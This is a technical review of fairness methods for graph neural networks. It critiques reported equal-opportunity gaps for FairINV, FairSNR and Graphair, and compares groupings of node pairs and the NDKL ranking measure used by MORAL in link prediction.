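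Some methods use no group data. One approach minimizes the loss for whichever set of people the model serves worst, but Wang and colleagues point out that this set may not correspond to any group the user cares about. FairINV instead infers groups without any known examples and trains the model to rely on patterns that hold in all of them. Two papers disagree about how well it works. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it didn't help on Pokec-z, where the gap was 3.5 points with FairINV and 2.1 with a GCN, at nearly the same accuracy (69.5% and 69.6%). Liu, Chen and colleagues report in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* that it reduced the gap on the same dataset from 7.6 to 2.2 points. They don't publish accuracy, but the AUC barely changed (75.4% and 75.8%). FairINV's own gap was fairly similar in the two papers, so whether it looks useful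 depends on the GCN's gap, which was 2.1 points in one and 7.6 in the other.

Liu and colleagues' own method, FairSNR, does use group data. It combines an adversary like FairGNN's with a causal constraint. A third network, the *intervener*, alters each person's representation by at least a minimum amount. Training rewards the model for predicting correctly from the original representation and for changing its prediction after the alteration. This is meant to produce a representation that keeps only what is needed to predict the label and drops other information, such as clues about the group. Because the adversary isn't given the label, FairSNR again targets independence from the group.

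| Dataset | AUC, GCN | AUC, FairSNR | F1, GCN | F1, FairSNR | ΔEO, GCN | ΔEO, FairSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 73.5% | 66.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 25.7 | 0.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | 73.8% | 68.3% | 82.6% | 85.8% | 10.6 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-z | 75.4% | 76.2% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Pokec-n | 74.9% | 77.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 5.7 | 1.7 |

FairSNR probably achieved its very small gap on German Credit by approving almost everyone. Its F1 of 82.4% is what a model gets by approving everyone, and the gap Liu and colleagues report, 0.36 ± 0.71, fits four runs with a gap of zero and one with a gap of 1.8 points, or about one woman in the test set. On Credit Defaulter, FairSNR's F1 is also closer than the GCN's to the 87.6% of a constant model, and its AUC is lower than the GCN's. The Pokec results are more promising, because FairSNR ranked people better than the GCN on both graphs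 and had a much smaller gap. Without accuracy or false-positive rates, though, readers can't work out how many people it put in the positive class.

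## Equal opportunity when the model predicts links

In link prediction, equal opportunity compares true-positive rates for pairs of people instead of individuals, so researchers must first decide which pairs to compare.

### Which pairs form a group?

To test a link predictor, researchers hide some of a network's links and check whether the model recovers them. The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) applies the usual notation to pairs of nodes, with Y = 1 if the pair has an actual link and Ŷ = 1 if the model predicts one. The true-positive rate is then the share of hidden links that the model recovers.

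Masrour, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, described two ways to group the pairs. The *mixed dyadic* grouping (a dyad is a pair) compares pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups. The *subgroup dyadic* grouping treats every combination of groups separately. If $r_g$ is the share of hidden links of type $g$ that the model recovers, the two gaps are

$$\Delta_{EO}^{\text{mixed}} = |r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{cross}}| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{EO}^{\text{subgroup}} = \max_g r_g - \min_g r_g.$$

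The choice can decide whether a test finds any gap at all. Suppose researchers hide 1,000 links.

| Type of link | Hidden links | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within group 0 | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| Within group 1 | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| All same-group links | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| Cross-group links | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The mixed gap is zero, but the subgroup gap is 20 percentage points. The model misses over a third of the links within group 1, and the good results for group 0 hide this. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) makes this objection to demographic parity for pairs, and the same arithmetic applies to equal opportunity. The mixed gap can never be larger than the subgroup gap, because each mixed rate is an average of subgroup rates.

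*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) adds a third grouping, which counts every link once for each of its two ends. Group 0 then has 1,400 link ends, of which the model recovers 1,180 (84%), and group 1 has 600, of which it recovers 420 (70%). This 14-point gap is probably the easiest to explain to users, because it compares the share of their own connections that the model finds in each group.

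Grouping pairs by subgroup is the most thorough approach, but it needs a lot of data. Two groups produce three types of pair, seven produce 28 and ten produce 55. On Cora, where Spinelli and colleagues used a paper's topic as the sensitive attribute, the subgroup gap was between 98 and 100 points for every model they tested. They report the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, so this is a measure of equalized odds. Some pairs of topics have very few links, and a type with two or three hidden links can easily have a rate of 0% or 100%.

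In *FairLP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested six link-prediction algorithms, none of them a graph neural network, on data from Google+, Facebook and the publication database DBLP. All six recovered links between men and women less often than links within a gender. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to how few cross-gender links the training data contains. Such links make up 15% to 26% of the links in these networks, but would make up 34% to 49% if people linked at random.

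### Thresholds, non-links and ranked lists

As with nodes, the gap depends on the threshold and disappears if every pair passes it. *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024) instead compares the average predicted probabilities of true links between groups, but groups with equal averages can still have different shares of their true links recovered.

In practice, the threshold often has to be much higher than in the test. A network of 1,000 people has almost 500,000 possible pairs, nearly all of them unlinked, so researchers usually test on a sample of the non-links. Suppose the model in the table wrongly accepts 5% of non-links. With 1,000 sampled non-links, it makes 50 false suggestions, and 94% of its suggestions are correct. On the full network, it would make about 25,000 false suggestions, and only 3% of its suggestions would be correct. The site would have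 to raise the threshold, and the 20-point gap might then grow or disappear.

The choice of non-links to sample also matters. On Pokec-z, almost half of all possible pairs join two regions, but only about 5% of links do. A model trained on randomly chosen non-links can therefore learn that a cross-region pair is probably unlinked, and give real cross-region links low scores. Researchers can remove this clue by sampling non-links with the same share of cross-region pairs as the links. But every type of pair then has the same base rate in the sample, so demographic parity and equalized odds no longer conflict in the test, though they would on the full network.

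Most sites show only the highest-ranked suggestions instead of applying a threshold, so recovery is low for every group. If researchers hid a tenth of Pokec-z's 432,569 links, a list of 1,000 pairs could recover at most 2.3% of them. When recovery is low, a gap in percentage points can look harmless, as it can with rare errors. Suppose a list of 100 suggestions for the network in the table contains 80 true links within group 0, 5 within group 1 and 15 across groups. The recovery rates are 13.3%, 2.5% and 7.5%. The subgroup gap is only 11 points, but the model is five times as likely to find a link in group 0 as in group 1.

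### Do existing links show who merits a connection?

In link prediction, the label records the reward itself, a connection between two people, just as the label in the NBA data records salary. Pairs of people who never had the chance to meet have label 0, so the equal opportunity criterion excludes them.

Masrour and colleagues give the example of a female software engineer whom a professional network seldom recommends to her male colleagues. Suppose that in the network above, another 200 cross-group pairs would have valued a connection but never met, and the model suggests 20 of them. The measured rate is still 80%, but the true rate for worthwhile cross-group connections is 180 out of 400, or 45%. Li and colleagues also measure demographic parity because it doesn't rely on existing links.

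Existing links can also go out of date quickly. Masrour and colleagues show friendships among first-year students at a Dutch secondary school in 2003 and 2004. They measure gender segregation by *modularity*, which is the share of links between students of the same gender minus the share expected if the same students had linked at random. Modularity fell from 0.30 in 2003 to 0.02 in 2004. A model that perfectly reproduced the 2003 friendships would have preserved segregation that had nearly disappeared a year later.

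One response is to treat any excess of same-group links as bias. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* for a model that generates artificial networks, aiming to make links equally likely within and across groups. This standard is demanding, since people from the same region may be connected simply because they live near each other. It seems reasonable for job contacts, but less so for neighbours who want to share a car.

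A new link is not always an advantage either. Li and colleagues describe lending platforms that give borrowers a lower credit score if their friends are likely to default. Such a platform could deny someone a loan because a model found more of their risky friends. In citation networks such as Cora, it is hard to see who suffers if a model finds fewer links between two topics.

### Graphair, reproduced and extended to links

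Graphair, a method by Ling and colleagues, learns to change a graph's edges and mask its features so that an adversary can't guess people's groups. Two other terms in the training objective keep the edited graph informative and similar to the original. Ling and colleagues tested it only on node classification.

Nijdam, Sprott and colleagues (2024) repeated these tests in *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* and then tried link prediction. For node classification, they got smaller gaps on both Pokec graphs but lower accuracy.

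| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reproduced | ΔEO, original | ΔEO, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 69.4% | 68.5% | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4% | 65.8% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Pokec-z | 68.2% | 65.2% | 2.8 | 2.2 |

On Ling and colleagues' advice, they trained for 10,000 epochs on Pokec instead of the published 500. They could only partly reproduce the claim that Graphair beats its competitors, but their tests supported the claim that feature masking and edge changes both help. The gap on NBA rose to 26.8 points without feature masking and to 9.1 without edge changes.

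For link prediction, Nijdam and colleagues used three citation networks, again with a paper's topic as the sensitive attribute. They multiplied the representations of two papers entry by entry and trained a classifier on the result. The table compares Graphair with a GCN trained with FairDrop. Each gap in the table is again the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Mixed gap | Subgroup gap |
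|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | FairDrop | 87.3% | 8.8 | 41.1 |
| Citeseer | Graphair | 79.2% | 1.1 | 11.3 |
| Cora | FairDrop | 90.4% | 17.3 | 98.5 |
| Cora | Graphair | 75.2% | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| PubMed | FairDrop | 92.3% | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| PubMed | Graphair | 82.3% | 2.6 | 8.0 |

Nijdam and colleagues conclude that Graphair offers a better trade-off for subgroups, though it loses 8 to 15 points of accuracy. I doubt the subgroup numbers. On Citeseer, they report that Graphair's demographic parity gap is 40.5 points with the mixed grouping and 2.9 with subgroups, which is impossible if both describe the same predictions. The mixed gap is also slightly larger than the subgroup gap on Cora and PubMed. FairAdj, a competing method, has the same problem on PubMed, where its equalized odds gap is 35.5 points with the mixed grouping and 16.7 with subgroups.

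Graphair's subgroup gap of 13.3 points on Cora is also surprisingly small. If the test set held a fifth of Cora's roughly 5,300 links, divided evenly among the 28 types, each type would have about 38. At a true-positive rate of 75%, chance alone would produce a subgroup gap of around 28 points. Graphair's advantage over FairDrop is smaller in the mixed results, which don't have this problem.

### Fairness in a ranked list

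Mattos and colleagues want to replace the mixed comparison with a measure that keeps every type of pair separate and gives more weight to the top of the list. They use *NDKL*, which comes from research on fair search results. At each position $k$, it compares the mix of pair types so far, $\hat\pi_k$, with a target mix $\pi$, which is the mix of links in the existing network:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\, D_{KL}(\hat\pi_k \,\|\, \pi).$$

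$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. Suppose the target is 60% within group 0, 20% within group 1 and 20% across groups. Two lists of ten pairs both contain six, two and two pairs of these types, so a measure that ignores order would score them the same. NDKL is 0.41 if the six pairs from group 0 all come first, and 0.19 if the types alternate as evenly as possible.

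Their method, MORAL, trains a separate model for each type of pair and then merges the three rankings. For each position, it picks the type that brings the mix closest to the target and takes that type's highest-scoring remaining pair. In the example, the first five places go to three pairs within group 0, one within group 1 and one across groups. MORAL had the lowest NDKL on all six networks that Mattos and colleagues tested. On Credit Defaulter, its NDKL was 0.01, compared with 0.67 for Graphair, and each method's top 1,000 suggestions were all true links.

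### Did the alternative hold up?

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the study on the same six networks, with three runs each. They first had to correct the published code, which calculated the target from the number of people in each group instead of the number of links, and used raw counts in the merging step where the formula requires proportions. The code for NDKL and for splitting the data was missing. They sampled non-links in the same proportions as links.

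The table gives NDKL and then precision among the top 1,000 pairs. A dash means the method ran out of memory.

| Method | Credit | Facebook | German | NBA | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAdj | – | 0.02 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.04 / 0.52 | – | – |
| FairWalk | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.92 | 0.03 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.53 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 |
| DetConstSort | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.97 | 0.02 / 0.95 | 0.01 / 0.75 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 |
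| MORAL | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.95 | 0.01 / 0.75 | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

MORAL again had or tied for the lowest NDKL, and Oldenburg and colleagues consider the original claims confirmed. But MORAL's accuracy advantage over DetConstSort, an older re-ranking method, disappeared. Mattos and colleagues had reported a precision of 0.00 for DetConstSort on Credit Defaulter and Facebook, which was probably an error.

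MORAL's low NDKL is less impressive than it looks, because the method minimizes the same divergence that NDKL measures. Unless one pair type runs out of candidates, the order of types in its list depends only on the target proportions, so even useless predictions would get the same score. The other methods also had little bias to remove. By my rough calculation, a randomly ordered list of 1,000 pairs with types in the target proportions has an NDKL of about 0.02, and most of the other methods' scores are close to that. Sampling the non-links to match the links probably helped, since even a random ranking of the candidates would have had about the right mix of types.

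Oldenburg and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and added a second measure, which compares the position-weighted mix of the whole list with the target. MORAL did best on this measure too, and some competitors clearly trailed it by more than chance would explain. DetConstSort scored 0.12 on both Pokec graphs, compared with 0.002 or less for MORAL. Oldenburg and colleagues also divided Credit Defaulter's cardholders into up to ten age groups. With ten groups, which give 55 types of pair, precision stayed at 0.97 or above, but both fairness measures got worse.

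Their evidence against demographic parity is weaker. They measured parity by comparing the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs within the top 1,000, where nearly all scores may be high. The usual version compares how often the model suggests each kind of pair, and would detect a list with too few cross-group suggestions. It would still miss differences between the two kinds of same-group pair, so the original objection holds even without the experiment.

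Using the existing network as the target is also a choice. Oldenburg and colleagues stress that a low NDKL means only that the list resembles that network, which may reflect past discrimination. MORAL can keep a model from worsening segregation but isn't designed to reduce it.

Neither study measured equal opportunity, although the two goals are related. For each type of pair,

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{suggestions of that type} \times \text{their precision}}{\text{hidden links of that type}}.$$

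If the list has the same mix as the hidden links, the recovery rates are equal only if precision is equal too. Suppose the model suggests 800 pairs for the network with 1,000 hidden links. Of these pairs, 480 are within group 0, 160 are within group 1 and 160 are across groups. If 90%, 60% and 75% of them are correct, respectively, the model recovers 72%, 48% and 60% of the hidden links in the three categories. NDKL is close to zero, but the subgroup gap is 24 points.

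On Credit Defaulter and the two Pokec graphs, almost all of MORAL's suggestions were correct, so it must have recovered nearly the same share of each type of pair. On NBA, a quarter of its suggestions were wrong. If most of those errors involved overseas players, MORAL could have a large equal opportunity gap on NBA despite its NDKL of 0.01. Detecting that gap would require the precision for each type of pair.
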